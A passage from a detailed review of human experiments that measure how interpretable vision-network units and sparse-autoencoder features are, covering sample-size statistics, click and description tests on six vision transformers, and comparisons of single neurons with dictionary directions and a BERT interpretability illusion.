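Scores also contain random error. The 2023 study collected 30 answers per unit, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 94%. Even if all 84 units of a network had a true score of 80%, their measured scores would probably range from about 60% to 95%. A list of a network's most interpretable units will therefore include some that scored high by chance. Distinguishing a unit at 80% from one at 90% takes about 100 answers per unit, which makes the difference between them twice its standard error.

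This standard error is valid only if the 30 answers are independent, but Zimmermann and colleagues collected them by showing each of ten sets of images to three people. If a set contains a misleading query image, all three are likely to get it wrong. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same set would raise the standard error from 7.3 to 8.6 points.

### Precision for a whole network

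A network's average score has two sources of error, the choice of units and the randomness of the answers:

standard error = √( σ²/N + w/(N × n) )

N is the number of units, n is the number of answers per unit, σ is the standard deviation of the units' true scores, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the units. The table uses σ = 0.15, from the pilot for the 2023 study, and w = 0.14. Each row has a total of 2,520 answers.

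| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error of the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 | 4.8 points |
| 84 | 30 | 1.8 points |
| 252 | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.8 points |

The second row is the design of the 2023 study. Each original score has an error of 1.8 points, and the baselines have errors too, so the transformer's corrected lead of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 3 points. Even if subtracting the baselines is the right correction, the data do not establish that the ranking reverses.

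Colin and colleagues examined the same trade-off in data from 80 neurons of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They drew 200 smaller samples for each design and calculated the standard deviation of the average score. With all the answers for each neuron, it was 0.029 for 10 neurons, 0.014 for 30 and 0.006 for 60. With all 80 neurons but only one answer to one image for each, it was 0.038. They concluded that covering more units matters more than measuring each one carefully, and designed their main study accordingly.

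The conclusion agrees with the formula, but these figures make large samples of units look more precise than they are, because any 60 neurons out of 80 will have nearly the same average as the full 80. The three figures shrink about as fast as expected for draws without replacement from a small pool of scores with a standard deviation of about 0.10. For 60 neurons drawn from many thousands, the error would be 0.10/√60, or about 0.013, twice the reported figure. The designs also used different numbers of answers, so the figures do not show how precise each design would be with the same number.

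The same data suggest that repeated answers to one image are partly redundant. Going from one answer per image to three reduced the standard deviation from 0.038 to 0.028, whereas three independent answers would have reduced it to about 0.022. Spreading a unit's answers over several images is therefore better than collecting repeated answers to the same image.

A study that collects one answer for each of thousands of units can rank networks but gives almost no information about any particular unit. Researchers who want to develop an automatic measure for single units need several answers per unit, as in the IMI dataset.

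Choosing images more carefully can also reduce the number of answers needed. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a written explanation describes a neuron's activations across all inputs, not only the strongest ones. It uses importance sampling, which favours the inputs that contribute most to the estimate and then weights the answers to compensate. This cut the cost by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform random sampling.

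### Comparing conditions within or between participants

Borowski and colleagues used a within-participant design, in which everyone saw every type of example. Someone who is good at the task is good at it in all conditions, so differences between people largely cancel out. The risk is that one condition affects the next through practice, fatigue or memory. Borowski and colleagues varied the order and the query images. They also rotated the image sets so that most sets appeared in all three conditions, but with different participants. This kept any one condition from getting all the easy images.

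In the occlusion experiment, each participant saw only one type of example. This between-participant design prevents carry-over and keeps sessions short, which suits online work. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it because it also lets researchers add another type of example later without repeating the old trials. However, it requires a larger sample. If a person's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a between-participant design needs four times as many people in total as a within-participant design to compare the conditions equally well.

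The groups must also be comparable. In the occlusion experiment, workers who saw examples had to pass a practice block, but workers without examples did not, because their practice trials had no obvious answer. The practice block may have removed some weaker workers only from the groups that saw examples, in which case the measured benefit of examples is slightly too large.

### Feedback and catch trials

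With feedback, a participant who has confused the two sides of the screen will notice after a few red frames marking wrong answers. But participants can also learn strategies from feedback that have little to do with the features. Each unit appears only once per condition, so people mostly apply what they learn from one trial to other units. They might learn that they can answer by elimination, or that the more striking photograph is often correct. The occlusion experiment avoided this by giving feedback only during practice.

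Catch trials protect against inattention, but how well depends on the pass mark. The last column of the table gives the probability that someone who clicks at random passes the catch trials.

| Study | Types of example per participant | Feedback in main trials | Catch trials needed to pass | Random clicker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | all three conditions | yes | no exclusions | – |
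| Zimmermann and colleagues, occlusion task | one | no | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | one | yes | 4 of 5 | 19% |

The online studies combined catch trials with other checks, such as practice trials and time limits. These checks matter because random answers pull every score towards 50%. If one participant in ten clicked at random and the others were right 85% of the time, the average would be 81.5%. Inattentive workers who passed the checks could therefore explain some of the gap between laboratory and online scores. Their random answers would also shrink the differences between conditions.

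Strict checks also limit the published scores to experienced and attentive workers. In the study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, and still rejected 43% of the responses, some of them only because the worker had taken part before. These checks don't detect elimination, because a participant who relies on it is paying attention and will usually pass the catch trials.

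## Can people point to a feature in a new image or say what it is?

In 2026, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tests that participants can't answer by ruling out a wrong image. The first measures localizability, or how well people can find a feature, by asking them to click where they expect it to respond in a new photograph. The second measures semanticity, or how well people can say what a feature represents, by asking them to write a short description of it. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, called semanticity "nameability".

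A person can be good at naming a feature but bad at locating it in a new image, or the reverse. For example, someone may correctly name a feature as water without knowing whether the shoreline or the open lake activates it more. Someone else may always click on the correct curve of an animal's back but have no word for it.

### The features and the display

Participants in both tests see one synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. Colin and colleagues made the heatmaps with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records the activation each time. Parts that tend to be visible when the activation is high get high values. In the click test, a new photograph appears below this display. The instructions include a warning that the feature may not be about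 the main object.

The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the final representation of each network. Earlier experiments mostly drew units at random, but here the researchers wanted features that do similar work in every network. They picked one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and trained a simple classifier on top of each network. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer:

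559 × 3 = 1,677 trials for each network

One feature can matter for several photographs, so there were fewer distinct features. After the researchers removed those that respond to most images, between 545 (CLIP) and 1,305 (ViT-B) remained. The results describe features that help a network recognise ImageNet objects, which may be easier or harder to understand than the rest of the dictionary.

### Scoring a click

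The score depends on how the clicked spot compares with the rest of the photograph's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p) / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the mean lies at the 70th percentile, so that m = 0.70. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the mean and the top, and scores

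0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.75

A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the bottom and the mean, and scores

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.35) / 0.70 = 0.25

The adjustment is needed because a feature may respond in one small spot or across half the picture, and the same percentile means different things in the two cases. With the formula, clicking a spot of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

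However, people who click at random do not average 0.5. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that they do, but the sentence is missing from the later version. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is

0.25 × m + 0.75 × (1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

which is 0.40 when the mean lies at the 70th percentile and 0.35 when it lies at the 80th. The more concentrated a heatmap is, the higher the percentile of its mean tends to be, so random clicks score lowest on the most concentrated features. Scores from different networks are therefore not on quite the same scale, although this error works against concentrated features.

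A more useful baseline would be how people score without any examples. In the occlusion task, participants could do fairly well by assuming that the main object matters most. The same assumption may help in the click test, because the researchers chose features for their contribution to recognising the object. The instructions discourage this assumption, but the researchers compared participants' scores with a calculated chance level, not with the scores of people who saw only the new photograph.

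### Scoring a description

Colin and colleagues score descriptions in two ways. The first, plausibility, measures how well a description fits the images. From each of the nine photographs, a program cuts out a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the peak of the heatmap, about a fifth of the picture. CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, then converts the description and each square into lists of numbers. Plausibility is the average cosine similarity between the description *t* and the nine squares *c*:

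plausibility = [ cos(t, c₁) + cos(t, c₂) + … + cos(t, c₉) ] / 9

CLIP represents texts and images somewhat differently, so even a good description scores far below 1. Scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with a different feature's images averaged 0.19.

Scoring descriptions against the cut-out squares gives people credit for saying more than the name of the object. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 when CLIP compares them with whole photographs. When CLIP compares them with the squares, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.290 and "stingray" scores 0.261.

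For the second measure, agreement, a language model judges how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. This requires no images, so it does not depend on how well CLIP recognises their contents. But agreement can be perfect even when everyone is wrong, for example if a feature responds to the grass under dogs and everyone writes "dog". Agreement is also a rough measure for any single feature, since each had about two and a half descriptions (4,470 descriptions across about 300 features per network).

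Neither measure tests whether a description predicts the feature's activation. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect, biased judge, but argue that using it for every network keeps its biases constant.

### Results for six vision transformers

The researchers recruited about 440 people on Prolific and collected more than 15,000 responses. They kept the 377 participants who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four catch trials correctly and finished in a normal amount of time. These participants gave about 13,400 responses.

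Two of the six networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, trained on large amounts of data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The table gives median localizability (as a percentage), median plausibility, and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored the same clicks again using heatmaps from a second method, HSIC.

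| Network | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

People could usually find the features. If the mean of a heatmap lies at the 70th percentile, the median score for ViT-B corresponds to a click in the roughly 8% of the photograph with the highest heatmap values, and the median score for DINOv2 corresponds to a click in the top 17%.

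Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. In the click test, this conclusion depends mostly on ViT-B, which scored significantly higher than each of the four foundation models. ViT-S was less than one point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3. When the researchers scored the clicks with HSIC heatmaps instead of RISE heatmaps, ViT-S fell behind both, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The order of the networks changed even though the two kinds of heatmap mostly agree on where a feature responds most. A click on the peak of the HSIC heatmap would score between 89 and 95 on the RISE heatmap.

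The descriptions are better evidence for the conclusion. Both supervised networks scored higher than all four foundation models, whether the researchers used CLIP or any of six other image-text models as the scorer. SigLIP's features ranked last every time, even when SigLIP was the scorer. CLIP's features ranked third with CLIP as the scorer but dropped to fifth with one of the alternatives.

The results also do not seem to depend on the particular dictionaries used. Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network from a different random seed, and between 50% and 84% of features, depending on the network, appeared in both autoencoders. When they restricted the analysis to these features, localizability changed by at most 3.3 points and the two supervised networks still scored highest.

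Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. A simpler possibility is that the supervised networks' final layers contain features that match nameable objects because training required them to sort images into labelled categories. The test also used features that help to recognise ImageNet categories. Testing features that matter for a different task, such as judging depth, would help to separate the two explanations.

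### Confidence and accuracy

People who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, although its descriptions ranked fifth of six for plausibility and its features were the hardest to find. They were much less confident about ViT-S, which had the most plausible descriptions. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between confidence and plausibility was only about 0.26.

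Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. This matters because other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features. The evidence is suggestive at best. Average confidence differs by only 0.3 points between the networks with the highest and lowest confidence, and a few people who tend to give high ratings could produce part of that difference. The comparison with localizability is also indirect, because confidence ratings came only from the description test.

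Even so, the mismatch is a reason to distrust studies that measure interpretability by asking people for their impressions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, asked 16 people without expertise in the field to look at displays of features and rate whether each was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Someone who confidently misreads a feature will answer "yes", and the rating won't reveal the mistake.

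### Task performance

More capable networks did not have more interpretable features. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with performance at dividing a scene into labelled regions, but neither was significant. Its correlation with performance at working out which parts of an image belong to the same object was close to zero. Colin and colleagues describe capability and interpretability as largely independent.

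Six networks are too few to support this. With six data points, a correlation is significant only if it is above about 0.81 or below about −0.81. The 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off. In the automated comparison of 835 networks, a correlation of about the same size counted as evidence of a modest decline.

The paper also mislabels its correlations as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the networks. With six networks and no ties, a Spearman correlation above 0.8 can only be 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 or 1, yet the paper reports values such as 0.84 and 0.91. Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores match the paper's figures for ImageNet accuracy and for human similarity judgments. The actual Spearman correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy is about −0.75, which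 is still not significant but looks much less like independence.

### Concentrated features

The best predictor of interpretability was locality, the degree to which a feature responds in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps of each feature's nine photographs with the Hoyer index:

H = (√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, L₁ is the sum of the heatmap values, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If *k* pixels have equal values and the rest are zero, L₁/L₂ equals √k. In a heatmap of 100 pixels, an equal response in 4 pixels gives (10 − 2)/9 = 0.89, in 25 pixels gives 0.56, and in all 100 gives 0.

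Averaged over each network's features, locality correlated significantly with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This is intuitive, because a small highlighted area shows people what to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the highlighted regions share. Consistent with this, people found DINOv3's features more easily than DINOv2's, and DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features.

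The index does not measure whether the active pixels are next to each other. Colin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since a few solid patches take less storage than scattered dots. The correlations were in the expected direction, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

The researchers used RISE heatmaps both to calculate locality and to score the clicks. If RISE produces blurry or noisy heatmaps for some networks, those networks will get low locality, and good clicks on their features will also get low scores. Plausibility depends on heatmaps too, because their peaks determine which squares CLIP receives, and a small square may miss much of what activates a diffuse feature. But this shared reliance on heatmaps probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. When the researchers scored the descriptions against whole photographs, the supervised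 networks were still ahead and the foundation models stayed in the same order. The scoring of agreement doesn't use heatmaps either.

But participants always saw the heatmaps, and a heatmap with one bright spot is easier to read than one with a broad glow. Locality may therefore predict how useful this display is. People who saw only the photographs might benefit much less from a concentrated feature.

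The IMI data give some reason to suspect this. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did in the two-choice task, which showed no heatmaps. This doesn't directly contradict Colin and colleagues' finding, because the IMI analysis covered only single units of convolutional networks, and participants did not need to know where in the image a unit responded. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared units within a network, whereas Colin and colleagues compared network averages, and a pattern across averages may not hold for individual features. Correlating locality and click scores feature by feature within each of the six networks would be a much better test than comparing network averages, which gives at most six data points.

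### Human judgments of similarity

Many researchers hope that networks will become easier to interpret if they represent images more as people do. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) examined this in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, using click data from 228 participants in the same six-network study. They measured alignment with the odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one least similar to the other two. A network is more aligned with people the more often its representations lead to the same choices.

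The images determine what kind of similarity the task measures. They can require coarse judgments about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, or fine judgments about visual detail, such as how two butterflies differ.

| Network | Localizability | Coarse alignment | Fine alignment | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
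| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 47.5 | 85.2 | 78.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7 | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3 | 87.8 | 83.9 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9 | 86.8 | 84.0 |

Coarse alignment correlated with localizability at 0.84 (p = 0.04), while fine alignment had a non-significant correlation of −0.41. Colin and colleagues infer that features are easier to understand when a network groups things into the same broad categories as people do.

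This result is fragile. CLIP and DINOv3 have the same localizability, although CLIP's coarse alignment is more than seven points higher. Using only the networks' rank order lowers the correlation to 0.77, which is no longer significant. In the longer paper, a second set of coarse judgments gave a correlation of 0.71, also not significant. That paper reports more than 30 correlations across the same six networks, so one or two should reach p < 0.05 by chance.

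*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports a different pattern in a comparison of DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on fine similarity judgments. In the click test, with 119 participants across three networks, localizability rose from 71.2 for the original to 86.8 for the retrained version. DINOv3, the third network, scored 78.1, not significantly different from the original DINOv2. Retraining also raised DINOv2's fine alignment from 86.8% to 95.5%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

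In the retraining experiment, higher fine alignment did go with better interpretability. The most likely reason for the conflict is that fine alignment hardly varied among the six networks, which all scored between 83.5% and 87.8%, so a relationship that appears only over a wider range would not show up. The retraining experiment is also better evidence about causes, because it compares two versions of one network instead of six networks that differ in many ways.

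The experiment does not show which effect of the retraining caused the improvement. The retrained features looked more localized and less visually rich, so the improvement may come from locality rather than from similarity to human perception itself. The loss of accuracy also suggests that retraining may have simplified the features by removing information the network had used to recognise objects.

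### Naming a feature without being able to locate it

Colin and colleagues found that their two tests ranked the networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility, and they suggest that one test may be enough in future. This may be reasonable for ranking networks, but the correlation does not show that a person who can name a feature can also find it.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested both abilities on the same features. Participants described two dictionary features and then predicted how strongly each would respond in each patch of new images. Most of the 16 people in the analysis correctly named the features as "branches" and "water". The predictions were less accurate, with average correlations between predicted and actual activation of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. These figures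 are imprecise because the study covered only two features and 16 people, but they show that a correct name can leave much of a feature's activation unexplained.

The feature did not respond at all to six of the new images. Only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. By contrast, every photograph in the click test contains a feature that mattered for the network's answer, so participants only have to locate it. Someone who believes that a feature responds to any water, when it responds only to water with ripples, may still click in the right place every time.

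### Which examples helped?

Every participant in the study by Colin and colleagues saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the scores don't measure how much each part contributed. Some participants may have ignored the synthetic image. Others may have looked mainly at the heatmaps, noticed that the bright area was always on an animal's head, and clicked on the head in the new photograph.

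Earlier findings are mixed on whether showing people the important part of an image helps them. In the occlusion task, blurring everything except the important part of each photograph did not improve people's choices, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that marking the most active patch made features easier to interpret. The display may also affect the comparison between networks, because synthetic images and heatmaps may be clearer for one network than for another.

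To separate the contributions of each part of the display, a study would need several groups of participants who judge the same features from different displays, such as photographs alone, photographs with heatmaps, or the synthetic image alone. Another group would see only the new photograph and click where they thought a feature was likely to be.

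## Are dictionary features easier to predict than single neurons?

Better photographs or clearer synthetic images cannot give a single meaning to a neuron that has several. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its nine maximally activating examples might show five cats and four cars. A participant who looks for what all nine have in common will find nothing, or will find a false pattern, such as shiny surfaces.

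A dictionary feature is a weighted combination of neurons, so it can sometimes separate patterns that single neurons mix. Let c be the strength of the cat pattern in an image and r the strength of the car pattern. Suppose two neurons in the same layer compute

n₁ = c + r

n₂ = c − r

Then (n₁ + n₂)/2 = c, so this combination responds only to cats, and the nine photographs that activate it most will all show cats. In a real layer, researchers don't know the right weights in advance, so they have to learn them from data.

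A mixed neuron is not necessarily hard in the two-choice task, however. If *k* patterns are equally common among a neuron's strongest photographs, and the nine examples are a random sample of these, the probability that the correct query image shows a pattern missing from the examples is

(1 − 1/k)⁹

This is only 0.2% for two patterns, but 13% for five and 39% for ten. A participant who notices both cats and cars can therefore still choose correctly, though they see fewer examples of each. If cats always activate the neuron more than cars do, the examples and the correct query images will all show cats, so participants can score 100% without learning that the neuron also responds to cars.

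### A matched feature for each neuron

Colin and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), the first version of the paper now called *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They started with 80 ResNet-50 units, spread over 43 layers, from the 2023 study of nine networks. Their dictionary method requires non-negative activations, so they replaced units in convolutional layers with the corresponding units in the normalisation layers that follow.

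For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of the whole layer. They then used a method called CRAFT to approximate the table of activations A with two smaller tables:

A ≈ Z · D, with no negative entries in Z or D

The dictionary D has ten rows, each a direction in the layer's activations, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each photograph. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. They ranked photographs by their activation in that direction and used the ranking to choose examples for the new feature.

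CRAFT built this dictionary of ten features from photographs that activate one neuron, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features from a large dataset. The experiment therefore tests whether those photographs contain a clearer pattern than the neuron itself, but not whether a dictionary for the whole layer would be easier to understand.

Each participant judged either 40 neurons or 40 dictionary features in the usual two-choice task, with photographs as examples. For neurons, the researchers drew the maximally activating examples at random from the top 150 photographs in the ImageNet validation set and the minimally activating ones from the bottom 20. Each neuron or feature had ten sets of images.

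The first version of the paper covers three experiments. The researchers recruited 560 people on Prolific and analysed 15,720 responses from the 393 who passed the practice and catch trials. The March 2026 revision reports on 481 participants and adds a second convolutional network, VGG16.

### Better scores, especially in deep layers

In all three original experiments, people chose correctly significantly more often with dictionary features than with neurons. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants and between units, so a few unusually easy features are unlikely to explain the result. The advantage grew with depth and was largest in the last of ResNet-50's four blocks. This fits the idea that neurons in late layers combine patterns from several categories, but late layers are also where people can most easily use categories as a shortcut.

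The second experiment was meant to remove that shortcut. The researchers searched the 400 least activating photographs for ten whose ImageNet labels matched those of the maximally activating ones. When they found too few, they searched again using broader categories from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning.

Dictionary features were still easier to predict than single neurons. Accuracy for neurons in the last block fell sharply, which suggests that categories had helped people predict those neurons. But the overall difference between the first two experiments was not significant, and neither was the change in the advantage of dictionary features. A statistical model that let this advantage vary with the strictness of the matching did slightly worse than a simpler model on a measure that penalises extra complexity (9,120 against 9,116, where lower is better).

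The control was weakest for neurons that respond strongly to one kind of object, where it mattered most. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to fish will rarely have fish among its 400 weakest photographs, so the search can usually match only a broad category such as animals. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that when they inspected the trials, the control seemed only partly successful.

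The dictionary may also have introduced its own category shortcut. The validation set has 50 photographs of each category, so a neuron's top 300 must come from at least six categories. Ten directions could divide these photographs largely by category. A feature's examples would then show mostly one kind of object, making the correct query image easy to match.

The third experiment repeated the second but replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with MACO images. Participants did significantly worse than with photographs alone, and they did worst with neurons in the deepest layers. In the occlusion task, mixing photographs with synthetic images had made no difference.

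### The choice of direction

An appendix to the first version describes a second way of choosing among the ten directions. The researchers took the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs, instead of across the neuron's top 300. When they tested these features with people, they found no significant difference from neurons. After further analysis of both rules, they kept the first for the rest of the study.

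The advantage of dictionary features appeared again in later experiments with new participants, so it was probably not a chance result from one group. But it depends on how the directions were chosen, which greatly limits what the study shows. The advantage holds for directions chosen because they dominate the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, and it disappeared with an equally reasonable choice from the same dictionaries.

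The revised appendix gives two reasons for choosing a direction by frequency. A direction chosen at random might capture only noise, since ten directions are probably more than a neuron needs. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's decision would favour the dictionary, because nobody had chosen the neurons that way. Both arguments are sound, but neither shows which photographs to count when measuring frequency.

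Participants also saw only one of the ten directions for each neuron. If a neuron responds to cats and cars and the chosen direction responds to cats, high accuracy shows that people understand the cat direction. To predict the neuron, they would need the car direction as well.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether the network uses the features that people find easier. For each photograph x, they set the activation of a neuron or direction to zero and measured the drop in the score of the network's output class:

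importance = score(x) − score(x without the feature)

In the first version, removing dictionary features reduced the score significantly more than removing single neurons in most of the network. This is partly because only ten directions reproduce the activity of a layer with many channels, so removing one takes away far more activity than removing a single neuron. The revised version describes dictionary elements more cautiously as "at least as decision-relevant as individual neurons".

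### Principal components of AlexNet

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for combinations of neurons, using an older technique and a different task. They compared the neurons of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, with principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

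The researchers chose points along each neuron or component, from its lowest to its highest value. For each point, they found the image patches whose activations across the layer were closest to that point, and arranged the patches in a strip. Participants saw the strip in its correct order and a shuffled version, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right.

On average, the 22 participants did better with principal components in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and in the first two fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Unlike the two-choice task, this test covers the range between the extremes. However, people can recognise a smooth transition without knowing what the feature is. For example, a component that runs from cats to cars could produce an orderly strip.

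The way the researchers made the strips probably also favoured principal components. Moving along a high-variance component changes the layer's activations a lot, so the closest patches should change visibly too. Moving along one neuron changes only a small part of the activations, so the closest patches may look much the same throughout. People could then fail to order the strip even if the neuron had a single, clear meaning.

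Dey and colleagues argue that components also give a more complete account of a layer. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components capture 80% of the variance in the activations, while capturing the same share takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. Principal components capture as much variance as possible by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons did.

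A layer cannot have more principal components than neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right and a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, some components must still mix several features, as some neurons do. Dey and colleagues show that neurons are not the best choice for AlexNet, but they do not test the larger dictionaries that researchers now use.

Some combinations of neurons are harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with random combinations of them, by rotating the space of activations. The number of different visual concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This is evidence against the suggestion in *Local vs distributed representations* that interpreting neurons might be no more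 meaningful than interpreting arbitrary directions.

### An automated comparison with sparse autoencoders

In their 2024 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues also used their software for the two-choice task to compare a layer's own units with features from sparse autoencoders. For one layer of GoogLeNet, they trained both ordinary and gated sparse autoencoders, varying the dictionary size and the degree of sparsity.

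The layer's own units scored 0.912 on average, and the autoencoders scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. Gated autoencoders preserved more of the network's performance at a given sparsity, but their features were not systematically easier to interpret. The researchers saw no strong benefit from either type.

They then tried ordinary autoencoders on a layer of ResNet-50 whose units scored 0.854. The dictionaries had ten times as many features as the layer had units. Their scores varied with sparsity, from 0.892 with an average of 233 active features to 0.922 with an average of 41. At best, the expected share of wrong choices fell from 14.6% to 7.8%.

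The paper's main text reports "no systematic difference" from this exploratory work. That is a fair description of the GoogLeNet layer, but in the ResNet-50 layer, every dictionary in the published comparison scored higher than the original units.

### Reasons for the different results

The choice of network explains much of the apparent disagreement. Colin et al. and Zimmermann et al. both found an advantage for dictionary features in ResNet-50. The result without a clear advantage comes from GoogLeNet, whose units already scored highest in the automated comparison, so its layer had little room to improve.

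Layer depth may also matter. People benefited most from dictionary features in the last block of ResNet-50, but the automated comparison used one layer from the second of ResNet-50's four blocks and one from the fourth of GoogLeNet's nine blocks. It therefore left out the layers where we would expect the largest gains based on the experiments with people.

The two-choice task probably also understates the difference, because it uses only the extremes of the activation range, where a mixed neuron may show just one of its patterns. *Local vs distributed representations* cites an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues in a language model, which sampled examples evenly from the whole range and found dictionary features substantially easier to interpret. However, one of the researchers scored all 162 features, which weakens that evidence. Colin and colleagues introduced click and description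 tests in 2026 that could avoid some of the shortcuts, but they used them only with dictionary features, so there are no neuron scores for comparison.

Differences in scoring are harder to assess because Zimmermann and colleagues had checked their software against people's answers for ordinary units, but not for features from sparse autoencoders. Other measures offer little help, since a dictionary can look better than a second one on one measure and no better on another. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several measures that researchers use to evaluate autoencoders on images, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the similarity between a feature's images, and found that they did not correlate with one another.

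How a network is trained can also change how interpretable its neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed to have sparse activity. In an automated test, another language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The active texts included weaker activations as well as the strongest. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for an ordinary model of the same width, and 57% for a much narrower one, so width alone accounts for about a third of the 30-point gain over the narrow model. Single neurons in such a network may be clear enough that a separate dictionary adds little, although the test did not include dictionary features for comparison.

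## What can each type of example reveal or hide?

For both neurons and dictionary features, people can learn from reference examples only what those examples contain. Natural examples cannot show a pattern that is missing from the dataset. Synthetic examples can, but the network may process them quite differently from photographs.

### One neuron in four collections of text

The clearest evidence that natural examples depend on the dataset comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model whose final layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 activations. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

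Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each of three text collections. Its strongest examples from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear explanation that failed in the other two.

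To find out how common this is, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the strongest examples for a randomly chosen neuron, some held the strongest examples for a random direction in the layer's activations, and the rest held random sentences. Two annotators noted whether each set had a pattern and which sentences showed it. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a matter of form, such as length, and had to appear in at least three sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were strong examples or random.

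| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

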